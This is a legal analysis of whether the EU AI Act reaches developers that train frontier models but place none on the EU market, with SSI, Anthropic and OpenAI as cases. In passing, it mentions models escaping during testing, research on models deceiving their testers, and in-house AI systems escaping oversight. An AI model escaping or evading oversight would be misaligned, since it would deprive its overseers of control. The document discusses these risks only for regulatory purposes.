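# Reach of the EU AI Act over AI developers that place no model on the EU market

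## The EU AI Act and developers that release nothing

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since then. Most of the rules concern AI systems, the finished tools that people and organisations use, and are stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses, such as software for sorting job applicants. A separate, much shorter chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that bring these models to the European market must document them. For the most powerful models, they must also test for serious dangers, protect the models from theft and report accidents. The Commission's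 AI Office supervises these companies and can fine those that do not comply.

The duties start when a developer first supplies a model commercially for distribution or use in the Union. A company can train a model of the most powerful class and use it on its own servers for years, to write code or design its successor, without supplying it to anyone. Some of the dangers arise before release, since thieves can copy an unreleased model and a model can escape during testing. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models.

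Whether the Act applies to a developer that places no model on the EU market depends more on a few definitions, and one distinction in particular, than on the Act's long lists of duties.

### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes between an AI model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which is the product around it. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the main component of such a system, and becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a chat window or web browsing tools. A company whose staff talk to an unreleased model through an internal chat page has a model and, most likely, a system.

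The distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI models matters because different events bring each under the Act. In the current text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 1 covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For models, it covers only "harmonised rules for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". Article 2, on scope, follows the same pattern, as does the definition of a provider, who bears most of the duties. A provider is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and then, under its own name, either places it on the market or "puts the AI system into service". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union, so a company that only uses its own AI system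 can still be its provider, but there is no equivalent route for models.

This asymmetry is unlikely to be a drafting error, since it appears in three consecutive articles. It matters in practice because the rules for systems mostly depend on the system's purpose, and an in-house research assistant does not obviously serve any of the high-risk purposes. The rules on dangerous capabilities are in the chapter on models, which applies under narrower conditions.

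Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream products. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, though that exception has difficulties of its own. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind courts. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes them as the Commission's interpretation, which will guide its enforcement. Frontier models exceed the compute threshold many times over, so the test's legal status makes no practical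 difference to their developers.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications).

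The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission tends to omit this step in its publicity. Its August 2025 announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, equates models presenting systemic risks with those above 10^25.

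How high is that bar in practice? Nvidia's H100, a chip that came out in 2022 and that many developers have used for training, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Ten thousand of them would therefore need

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the bill comes to roughly $14 million. This is a crude estimate, and it leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it shows that the threshold is well within the reach of any company that has raised billions.

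A model can meet the Act's test for dangerous models without being released, because the test is whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which can happen even if nobody outside the developer ever hears of the model. The duties, though, fall on the model's provider, and a developer becomes the provider only by placing the model on the market.

The definition of systemic risk supports arguments both for and against covering an unreleased model. It covers risks with a significant impact on the Union market because of a model's reach, and a model that nobody outside the company can use has practically no reach. It also covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, which an unreleased model could cause. But in either case the risk must be one that can spread at scale "across the value chain", and a model with no buyers has hardly any value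 chain. The drafters seem to have had in mind a model that thousands of other businesses build on, so that its faults spread to those businesses.

### The duties and their dates

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level.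 They must also report serious incidents, keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure, and, under a separate duty, notify the Commission that the model exists. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could expect developers to cooperate but could not enforce the duties. Under the European Commission's timetable, its power to enforce them, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These dates apply according to when a model reached the market, so the timetable gives no starting date for a model that never does.

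In the summer of 2026 the EU made its first substantial amendments to the Act. The amending law, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law entered into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. An unofficial guide with the same title lists eleven changes and no rollback of any rule already in force, which would include the duties on models.

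Parts of the amendment do concern AI models. One recital, for example, explains that providers of AI models, and no longer only those of high-risk systems, may in exceptional cases process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. But the amendment did not change the wording that determines whether an unreleased model falls under the Act, which is in the scope article and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". By then it was publicly known that developers were keeping powerful models in-house, and the legislature had the opportunity to revise that wording.

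### Safe Superintelligence

The clearest example of a developer that releases nothing is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a single product, a safe form of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and to release nothing before it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the founders wrote that there would be "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They chose Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv, both outside the EU, for their offices.

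Investors have put more money into this plan than most companies with products ever raise. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. The following February, while another round was being arranged, Fortune (2025) noted that the company had no revenue. That round closed in April, raising $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The Decoder reported that even the investors had seen little of the research, and that Google was supplying significant quantities of its own AI chips. In July 2026 Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's work and agreed to give the company access to its new Vera Rubin chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the deal would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Published totals for the money raised range from about $7 billion to $8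 billion. The higher figure is the sum of the three rounds if Nvidia invested $5 billion, as the forecasting company FutureSearch and the Israeli newspaper Globes both report.

SSI has changed its leadership and may have changed its plan. Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy the company in 2025, though Gross left for Meta soon afterwards. Sutskever became chief executive and told staff and investors, in a message that SSI (2025) posted on its website, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, covered in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he acknowledged that even a direct attempt to build superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* describes this as a softening of the original plan.

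In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within days, but it did not. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated his claim, along with speculation about what the model could do and the more believable news that investors were pressing for signs of a product. In the autumn FutureSearch described SSI as a company of about 50 people that had shipped no model, product or paper, and estimated an 8% chance that it would release or announce anything before the end of the year.

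FutureSearch's longer forecasts bear more directly on the law. They give a 42% chance that SSI shows the public nothing through 2028. The most likely first output is a research publication or a demonstration, at 30%, followed by a hosted model or developer interface, at 21%. A research paper does not supply anyone with a model, though a public demonstration might, depending on who could use it and from where. SSI could therefore quite easily show the public something and still place nothing on the EU market.

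Nobody outside SSI can say whether it has already trained a systemic-risk model, since the company has published nothing about its training runs. It certainly has the resources to train one. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's computing capacity in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would power about 200,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^25 operations in under two days. Newer chips would do it faster. However, FutureSearch does not expect SSI to have a frontier-class model until about April 2031, and expects it to show the public nothing before then. If that is right, SSI could spend several years with models that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk but that are well behind the best. A provider in that position would have a fair argument for rebutting the presumption, though SSI may never need to make it as long as it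 supplies nothing.

### Companies that sell some models and keep others

Most powerful unreleased models belong to companies that sell other models in Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI both do so while holding back far stronger models, according to the more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills in November 2026. One of these, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies have been debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training.

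That seems right about the risk but is less secure as a statement of the law, and the difficulty is different for these companies than for SSI. Anthropic and OpenAI are already providers under the Act because they have placed models on the Union market. Both have signed the Code of Practice. The AI Office supervises them, has their documents on file, and can fine them if they break the rules for the models they sell. It is unclear whether any of this extends to the models they keep. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to a particular model, so providing one model does not automatically make a company the provider of the next. However, the model in the laboratory is often an early version of one that will go on sale, or closely related to one already on sale, and it can be hard to tell where one model stops and another begins.

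SSI has released no model, has no European customers or product, and has made no notification, so the AI Office would first have to establish that the company is a provider at all. Anthropic or OpenAI could move some of the way towards the same position by keeping every new model for internal use. Their older models would still be on sale in Europe and would keep both companies under the Act, but their most capable models would never have been placed on any market.

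## What counts as placing a model on the Union market

Under Article 3(3), a developer becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Article 3(9), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke publishes, defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of the model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it.

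Taken together, the Act's definitions make a developer a model's provider when it first supplies the model, under its own name and in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution or use on the Union market. Read literally, they mean the developer has no status before then, although the European Commission expects to be notified of some models before their training ends. The Act calls the businesses it regulates "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Training a model does not by itself make a company any of these. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines similarly says that AI companies must comply "if they are providers placing such a model on the Union market".

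Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place models on the Union market, wherever they are based. A provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing its model on the Union market. For example, the Act applies to a Californian company that sells access to its model in Spain, but a Parisian company does not become a model provider under the Act by selling access only in Canada.

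Article 2(1)(c) also applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if people in the Union use the output of their AI system. The Act has no equivalent rule for models. If an American consultancy uses an American model to write a report for a client in Lyon, the consultancy may have duties as the deployer of a system, but sending the report to Lyon does not place the model on the Union market.

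### What product law means by supply

The Act's drafters took these terms from EU product law, where they determine when a toy, a lift or an X-ray machine must meet European safety rules. The standard explanation of the terms is in the European Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice. The guide predates the Act, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to it for the meaning of placing a model on the market. Neither the guide nor the guidelines are binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the authorities that enforce product rules rely heavily on the guide, according to *The New Blue* (2022), a summary of the 2022 revision by the law firm Cooley.

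Under the Blue Guide, supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a product, excluding intellectual property rights. A sale, loan, hire, lease or gift qualifies, and the product need not physically change hands. This definition fits physical goods better than language models. Most customers of AI companies use an application programming interface, or API, through which their software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. They never own or possess the model, so the closest of the guide's examples is probably hire. Recital 97 of the Act removes most of the doubt by listing APIs, alongside software libraries, downloads and physical copies, as ways of placing a model on the market. A recital cannot override an article, but there is little conflict here, because letting customers run their requests through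 a model is supplying it for use in the ordinary sense.

Offering to supply a product before the manufacturer has finished making it does not place it on the market. In one of the guide's examples, a European customer orders a machine from a catalogue in April, the manufacturer builds it in China and ships it in June, and it is placed on the market in June. By analogy, a developer could sign up European customers for a model still in training without becoming its provider. Under the guide, authorities can check a finished product sold online from outside the Union once the seller targets European buyers, but the product is placed on the market only when the seller confirms an order. On this view, a developer that announces a finished model to Europeans on Monday and opens the first European account on Thursday would place it on the market on Thursday.

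The word "first" applies differently to models and goods. Product law applies it to each individual unit, so a company that has sold a thousand kettles still places the next one on the market for the first time. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run (the main run, which gives a model its general abilities) as the same model, before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that under the draft a developer's own modifications could create a new model, and that the final version ruled this out.

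If a company sells an early version of a model in Europe and keeps a better-trained version of the same base for itself, the Commission considers both versions to be one model, which the company has already placed on the market as its provider. If the company instead starts a new pre-training run, the result is a new model, which it has not yet supplied to anyone.

### Commercial activity and the Union market

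A supply counts only if it takes place in the course of a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide explains as providing goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can meet this condition. Under the guide, this depends on how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists would normally be left out. The Commission seems to have intended a similar distinction for models. Its draft guidelines set the rough threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 training operations. It raised the figure to 10^23 partly because several of the smaller models it had looked at came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A company with billions of dollars from investors would struggle to use this exception, because giving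 its model away would presumably still be part of its business.

The supply must also be for the Union market. Under the guide, a product made in a member state for export is not placed on the Union market, so training a model in Europe is not enough. An online offer counts if the seller directs its activities to a member state. Signs of this include the languages offered, the means of payment and the places the seller delivers to. It is not enough that people in Europe can open the website. The Court of Justice had drawn the same distinction in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a pair of cases about when consumers can sue a foreign trader in their own country's courts.

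The law firm Noerr reports that the guide defines an end user as any person or company resident or established in the Union to whom somebody makes a product available. Noerr also points out that the legislature has not written this definition into the product laws concerned. If the definition carries over to models, it covers a Munich company with an American API account but not an American tourist who opens a chatbot in Munich.

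### Products made for one's own use

The guide lists several situations in which a product is not placed on the market. The most important for unreleased models is when a manufacturer makes a product for its own use. This exclusion does not apply if the relevant law covers own use, as the machinery rules do. The Act covers own use only for AI systems, so a model that only its developer uses should fall within the exclusion. A finished model that the developer only stores should also not count as placed on the market, because the guide excludes stock that the manufacturer is not yet supplying to anyone.

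In one of the guide's worked examples, a maker of personal computers in the EU gives some of its machines to its employees, and the Commission concludes that it has placed them on the market. As Cooley pointed out, this appears to conflict with the own-use exclusion, which the guide retains. Treating each employee as a second person who receives a computer would reconcile the two, but then very little that a company makes would ever be for its own use. Elsewhere in the guide, the Commission classes an employer's supply of a product to its staff as putting it into service. That seems the better description, and putting a model into service does not trigger the Act. Even so, a developer with staff in the Union would have to explain why the example does not apply to it.

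The Court of Justice has rejected an own-use argument in product liability law. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish health authority had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys and used it in one of its own hospitals, where it ruined a kidney. The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, the phrase in the product liability rules of the time that corresponds to placing on the market. The Court held that it had, because it had used the fluid to provide a medical service. The case concerned compensation under a different law, and the service was for a patient. It would help the AI Office against a developer that uses its model to serve outsiders, but much less against one that uses its model only to write its own code.

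### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples of how a developer can place a general-purpose model on the market. In four of them, someone outside the company obtains a copy. The developer may publish a software library or package, upload the model to a public repository for download, hand over a physical copy, or copy the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. In two more, the customer uses the model through an API or a cloud computing service without receiving a copy. Another two involve finished products: a chatbot that people use through a web page, and a mobile app from an app store. In the ninth, the company uses the model for certain internal processes, and nobody outside the company needs to receive or operate it.

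The first eight all require that the model become available for the first time on the Union market, so a launch in the United States alone does not match any of them. According to Orrick, the draft did not consistently specify which market, and the Commission added the reference to the Union in the final version.

The example of the customer's infrastructure shows that a supply does not have to be public. A developer that installs its model for a single bank in Frankfurt, under a confidentiality agreement, has placed it on the Union market as surely as one that launches a chatbot. A company can thus appear to have released nothing and still be a provider. The chatbot and the app raise a different point, because the user receives an AI system and the model is only a part of it. Recital 97 deals with this by treating a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system of its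 own and makes that system available. (The recital adds systems that the provider puts into service, which matters for models used in-house.)

Public repositories are harder to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's reading. Suppose an American company uploads a model to a site that anyone in the world can use, with instructions in English and no mention of Europe. Under the Blue Guide's test for online sales, the fact that Europeans can reach the page is not enough. But the Commission's example suggests that such an upload is a standard way of placing a model on the Union market, as long as people there can download it. The example would probably prevail in practice, because a free download has no delivery area or payment page to indicate whom the developer was targeting, but a developer could reasonably contest that reading.

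The guidelines also identify the provider when several parties are involved. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, not the repository's operator. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A company that commissions a model from another and markets it is the provider, because Article 3(3) requires a provider both to develop the model, in-house or by commission, and to market it under its own name. A laboratory that trained models only on commission, for clients that sold them under their own brands, could in principle do a great deal of frontier work without being the provider of any of those models.

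### Models that arrive inside another company's product

Many models reach users through products that other companies build on them. A developer that supplies its model to such a company on the Union market is the model's provider. The company that builds and sells the product may be the provider of the AI system, in which case the two companies have separate duties.

It is less clear who the provider is when a developer supplies its model to another company outside the Union, and that company later brings a system built on the model to Europe. The developer has supplied nothing on the Union market, and the company selling the system has not developed a model. If neither were the provider, nobody would be responsible for the model under the chapter on models. The European Commission therefore treats the model as on the Union market once the other company places the system there or puts it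 into service there. It treats the developer as the provider, unless the developer has excluded the distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. If the developer has excluded all of this, the company that brings the system to Europe becomes the provider of the model.

The Commission does not prescribe a form for the exclusion. A contract term that names the Union and forbids customers to build the model into products for sale or use there would presumably be enough, but a general promise to obey local law would not. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models withheld the licence from people living in the EU and companies based there, but allowed Europeans to be end users of products that incorporate the models. This falls short of the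 later guidelines, because the models could still reach the Union market inside those products, which the exclusion has to prevent. It is unclear whether a clause is enough if the developer knows that a customer is ignoring it and keeps the account open.

This reading serves the Commission's stated aim that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply. Recital 97 supports that aim to the extent that the rules on models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. The reading fits less well with Article 3(3), which requires a provider both to develop the model, or have it developed, and to place it on the market. Without an exclusion, the Commission attributes one company's sale in Europe to another company that may not have known of it. If there is an exclusion, the Commission treats a company as the provider even though it neither developed nor commissioned the model.

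The second result also fits poorly with the Commission's rule for companies that modify other people's models. Normally such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then its duties as a provider of a general-purpose model cover only the modification. Under the exclusion rule, however, a company can become the provider of an entire model without training any of it. A court could accept this result as the only way to avoid a gap in the law, or hold that closing the gap is a job for the legislature.

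### Four cases

A developer in California sells API access only to businesses in the United States, and its terms forbid use in the Union or in products meant for it. It has not placed its model on the Union market, so it is not a provider, however powerful the model. This is still true if people in Berlin can read its website, or if a customer's employee logs in during a business trip to Rome. The Blue Guide has a comparable exception for goods that a consumer buys abroad in person and brings home for personal use. The answer would change if the developer started accepting accounts from companies in the Union. It is less certain if an American customer shares its account with a subsidiary in Munich, because the model would then be used in the Union under an American contract. Much would depend on what the developer had permitted.

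Suppose one of the American customers builds the model into a tutoring app and sells the app in Germany. If the developer's terms don't mention Europe, the Commission would treat the model as on the Union market from the day the app goes on sale, and the developer as its provider. The developer would owe the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. It should also have appointed its European representative before the app went on sale, which it could do only if it knew the customer's plans. A developer that wants to stay out of Europe therefore takes a risk if its terms don't mention Europe, because any customer could bring its model onto the Union market.

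If the contract contains a clear exclusion, the maker of the app becomes the provider of the model. It would then have to document how the developer trained the model and, for a systemic-risk model, secure servers it does not control. It could not do most of this without the developer's help, so its realistic choices are to negotiate for that help or to keep the app out of Germany. The developer stays outside the chapter on models, but only if it adds the exclusion before the app goes on sale. A later exclusion cannot undo a first making available that has already happened.

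A free preview open to Europeans is the easiest of the four cases to decide. If a company that has never sold anything puts its model on a chat page where anyone, including people in the Union, can register and use it, the company places the model on the Union market and is its provider. Under Article 3(10), it does not matter that the preview is free, and a company that is trying out its future product on the public is acting in a business context.

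The Blue Guide does not treat pre-production units that a manufacturer transfers for testing as placed on the market, so the company might argue that its model is still a prototype. That exception makes sense for a device sent to a test laboratory, but it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that thousands of strangers use for their own purposes. Test access for a single European partner is a less clear case. The guide also excludes products shown under controlled conditions at trade fairs and demonstrations, so the company could have its own engineers operate the model at an event in Barcelona, with a sign saying that it is not yet for sale. If the company wants to offer a public preview without taking on the duties, it must refuse European users from the start.

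The last developer has made no offer or agreement to supply its model to anyone, so it does not meet the first element of the definition, supply. It is therefore not a provider, even if its model is far above 10^25 operations and more capable than anything on sale. As far as outsiders know, SSI is in this position. Showing the work to an investor, as SSI did for Nvidia, is not supply, because the investor gets no right to use the model. Keeping the model on rented servers is probably not supply either, because the server owner stores the files but is not allowed to run them for itself. If someone stole a copy of the model and posted it on a European website, Europeans could use it, but the developer would still not be a provider because it would not have supplied the model to them.

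## Models used only inside the company that made them

Under the Act's definitions alone, a developer that supplies its model to nobody is not the model's provider. Recital 97 makes this less certain because it also covers models inside systems that a company never sells but puts into service, possibly for its own use. Read literally, this means an internal chat page for staff could bring an unreleased model under the Act, much as a sale would.

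### Two sentences of recital 97

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, when the provider of a general-purpose model builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models should then continue to apply alongside those for systems. The recital adds that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies).

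Suppose an engineer in Dublin uses the company's internal chat page to ask an unreleased model to find a bug in some training code. The company has built the model into a system and, it seems, put that system into service for its own use in the Union, so the model counts as placed on the market under the integration sentence. But finding the bug is an internal process, so the duties do not apply under the internal-use sentence. The phrase "in any case" normally means "whatever else is true", so the natural reading is that the internal-use sentence is an exception to the integration sentence.

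A purely internal process must meet two conditions to benefit from the exception. If E stands for "the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties" and R for "the process affects the rights of natural persons", then the exception applies if

(not E) and (not R),

and is unavailable if E or R is true. Failing one condition is enough to lose it. The last of the nine examples in the European Commission's guidelines approaches the matter from this side. There, a model counts as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to what the company supplies to others, or affects people's rights in the Union. The words "in the Union" are the Commission's addition, and what they require depends on where the staff, customers and affected people are.

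The Commission's example goes further than the recital. A company that loses the recital's exception only returns to the general rule, under which it owes the duties if it has placed the model on the market. Under the integration sentence, internal use can meet that condition only if the company has built the model into a system and put the system into service. Under the Commission's example, internal use is enough by itself. The difference will rarely matter, because staff get little use out of a model without an interface or tools, but it could matter for a model that the company is still testing.

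The guidelines' passage on integration goes further. The Commission repeats the integration sentence there without the exception, and describes integration as a way of placing a model on the market in addition to the nine examples. Read alone, the passage would cover every in-house assistant in the Union. The Commission can hardly have intended this, since it would make the two conditions in the ninth example almost pointless.

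The sentence immediately after the exception states that systemic-risk models, because of their potentially significant negative effects, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On one reading, this limits the exception to ordinary models, so a company that uses a systemic-risk model only in-house would still have duties. That reading would cover most of the unreleased models that people worry about. On another reading, the "relevant" obligations are those that a provider has once its model is on the market, and "always" rules out other exemptions, such as the one for open-source models.

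The alternative reading fits better with the rest of the recital, in which the duties start when the model reaches the market. If the legislature had wanted to withdraw the exception from the most powerful models, it could have said so in a few words. But the sentence about the special dangers of some models comes directly after an exception for models in general, which makes it look like a reason to treat the dangerous ones differently. A court that wanted to bring unreleased models under the Act could use this placement as one of its strongest arguments.

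### Pistillo's argument

The fullest case for covering in-house models comes from Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether advanced models can deceive the people who test them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines arguments on both sides and calls the question open, but he thinks that the Act covers most in-house use. His main argument has the following steps:

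1. The models that frontier companies use in-house are usually general-purpose models, and often the most capable ones they have.
2. To get much out of such a model, a company must give it tools, data and permissions, which means building it into an AI system.
3. A company that makes the system available for its own use in the Union puts it into service.
4. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market.
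5. Therefore the duties for models apply from that moment.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of AlphaEvolve's own underlying models. The models could not have done this without the surrounding software. The third step follows from the definition of putting into service, which expressly includes own use. Pistillo accepts that a model that is not part of such a system would not be covered, but he expects few cases, since companies generally integrate a model into a system before releasing it.

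He acknowledges, against this, that Article 2 treats systems and models differently, that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research, and that recital 97 itself ties the duties to the market. He concedes that on the surface these texts "seem to leave no doubt", but replies that the integration sentence has already dealt with the difference between systems and models. He wonders whether the legislature saw no need to mention putting models into service in Article 2 because the recital would cover it. That is possible, but it would be an odd way to legislate, since the scope of a law belongs in its articles.

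Pistillo also tries a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes making a model available for the company's own business. He relies partly on the EU's Deforestation Regulation, where acting in the course of a commercial activity includes using goods in one's own business. But the comparison supports the opposite reading at least as well, because the legislature wrote own use into that law's definition but not into the AI Act's definition of making available. He also cites the Commission's ninth example as if it covered any model "used for internal processes", omitting the two conditions that follow those words. He ultimately doubts the argument himself, because it would remove nearly all the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

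Pistillo's last argument is that if in-house general-purpose models were outside the Act, it would cover in-house systems built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest. That would be perverse, but it follows only if excluding a model also excludes the system that contains it. The argument for exclusion does not depend on that assumption, as Pistillo acknowledges in a footnote. An in-house hiring tool would remain a high-risk system whatever model it contained. The company would escape only the duties for models, including those on dangerous capabilities. That is a serious gap, but it could just as well result from the legislature's design as from a misreading of the Act.

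The argument therefore depends on the move from the fourth step to the fifth, which has two problems. The smaller problem is that the integration sentence applies when the *provider* of a model builds it into a system, and a company becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market. The sentence also has the duties "continue" to apply, which suggests that they had already begun. So it may mean only that a company with a model on the market cannot escape its duties by building the model into a system. Pistillo does not discuss this reading. But it also has a weakness, because there would be no reason to treat a model as placed on the market if the company had already placed it there.

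The larger problem is the sentence on internal use, which Pistillo never answers. He quotes it in full in a footnote as one of the texts that favour exclusion, but concludes that a general-purpose model falls under the Act once its developer puts a system containing it into service, with no further condition. Apollo Research's own summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), also names only one exception, for scientific research, and does not mention purely internal processes.

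With the exception included, the argument supports only the conclusion that the duties apply if a company builds its model into a system, puts the system into service *and* uses it for something that is essential to outsiders or affects people's rights. This limit matters most for AI that carries out AI research, the use that most concerns Pistillo, because improving the next model can be entirely internal. He could reply that such research is essential to the products of any company that sells models, but that argument would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic and not to SSI. He could also reply that the exception does not protect systemic-risk models, which would apply to all three companies if a court accepted that reading of "always".

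### The limits of a recital

Both sentences are in the preamble, which limits their legal effect. Pistillo cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) for the principle that a recital may help interpret a rule. In the same sentence, the Court added that a recital cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Later judgments rule out interpreting those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Pistillo uses these cases to reject a broad remark about researchers in recital 109, but does not apply them to recital 97.

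The case law limiting the weight of recitals weakens the argument for coverage more than the argument against it. A developer that releases nothing can rely on Articles 2 and 3 alone, but anyone who argues that the Act covers its model has to rely on the recital's sentence about integration.

The exception for internal use appears in a recital, so it cannot cancel duties that the Act's articles impose. A company that sells API access to a model in Europe has placed that model on the market under the articles, and keeps its duties even if it also uses the model in-house. The exception therefore matters mainly for models that could count as on the market only through the recital's sentence about providers integrating a model into their own AI systems.

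The text gives some support to the view that that sentence only explains the articles and does not add to them. The Blue Guide describes supply as a dealing between two persons, but the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes "supply" for the provider's own use. Under the Act, then, a company can supply a system to itself, and perhaps it can do the same with the model inside. However, supply for own use appears only in the definition of putting into service, a term the legislature reserved for systems. Treating a model as placed on the market because its developer uses it in-house comes close to adding words to Article 2. A court might accept this for the sake of the Act's aims, but the wording favours the developer.

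It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases, and commentators emphasise different risks. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover such models and that companies cannot assume otherwise, which is sound advice for their lawyers. She considers the question especially pressing where AI systems help build their successors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, worry that in-house systems could escape oversight in the United States and the EU, and they list ambiguity about scope among three gaps that could allow this. The two views are compatible, since a careful company has reason to comply with an unclear rule even if a less careful one could use the ambiguity as a defence.

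### Training a successor, serving a client, hiring staff

As an example of how the test works, a company might build an unreleased model into an internal assistant and put the assistant into service in the Union. The company might use the assistant to train the next model, do research for a paying client, or screen job applicants.

To train a successor, the company might have the model write code, invent practice problems and grade the new model's answers. If the company has no product, no third party depends on this work, and it need not affect anyone's rights. The use meets both conditions, so the exception applies. This result is uncomfortable because recital 110 lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk, and the Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research in the same way. A company with no product could use a model for this purpose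 and have no duties for it under the chapter on models.

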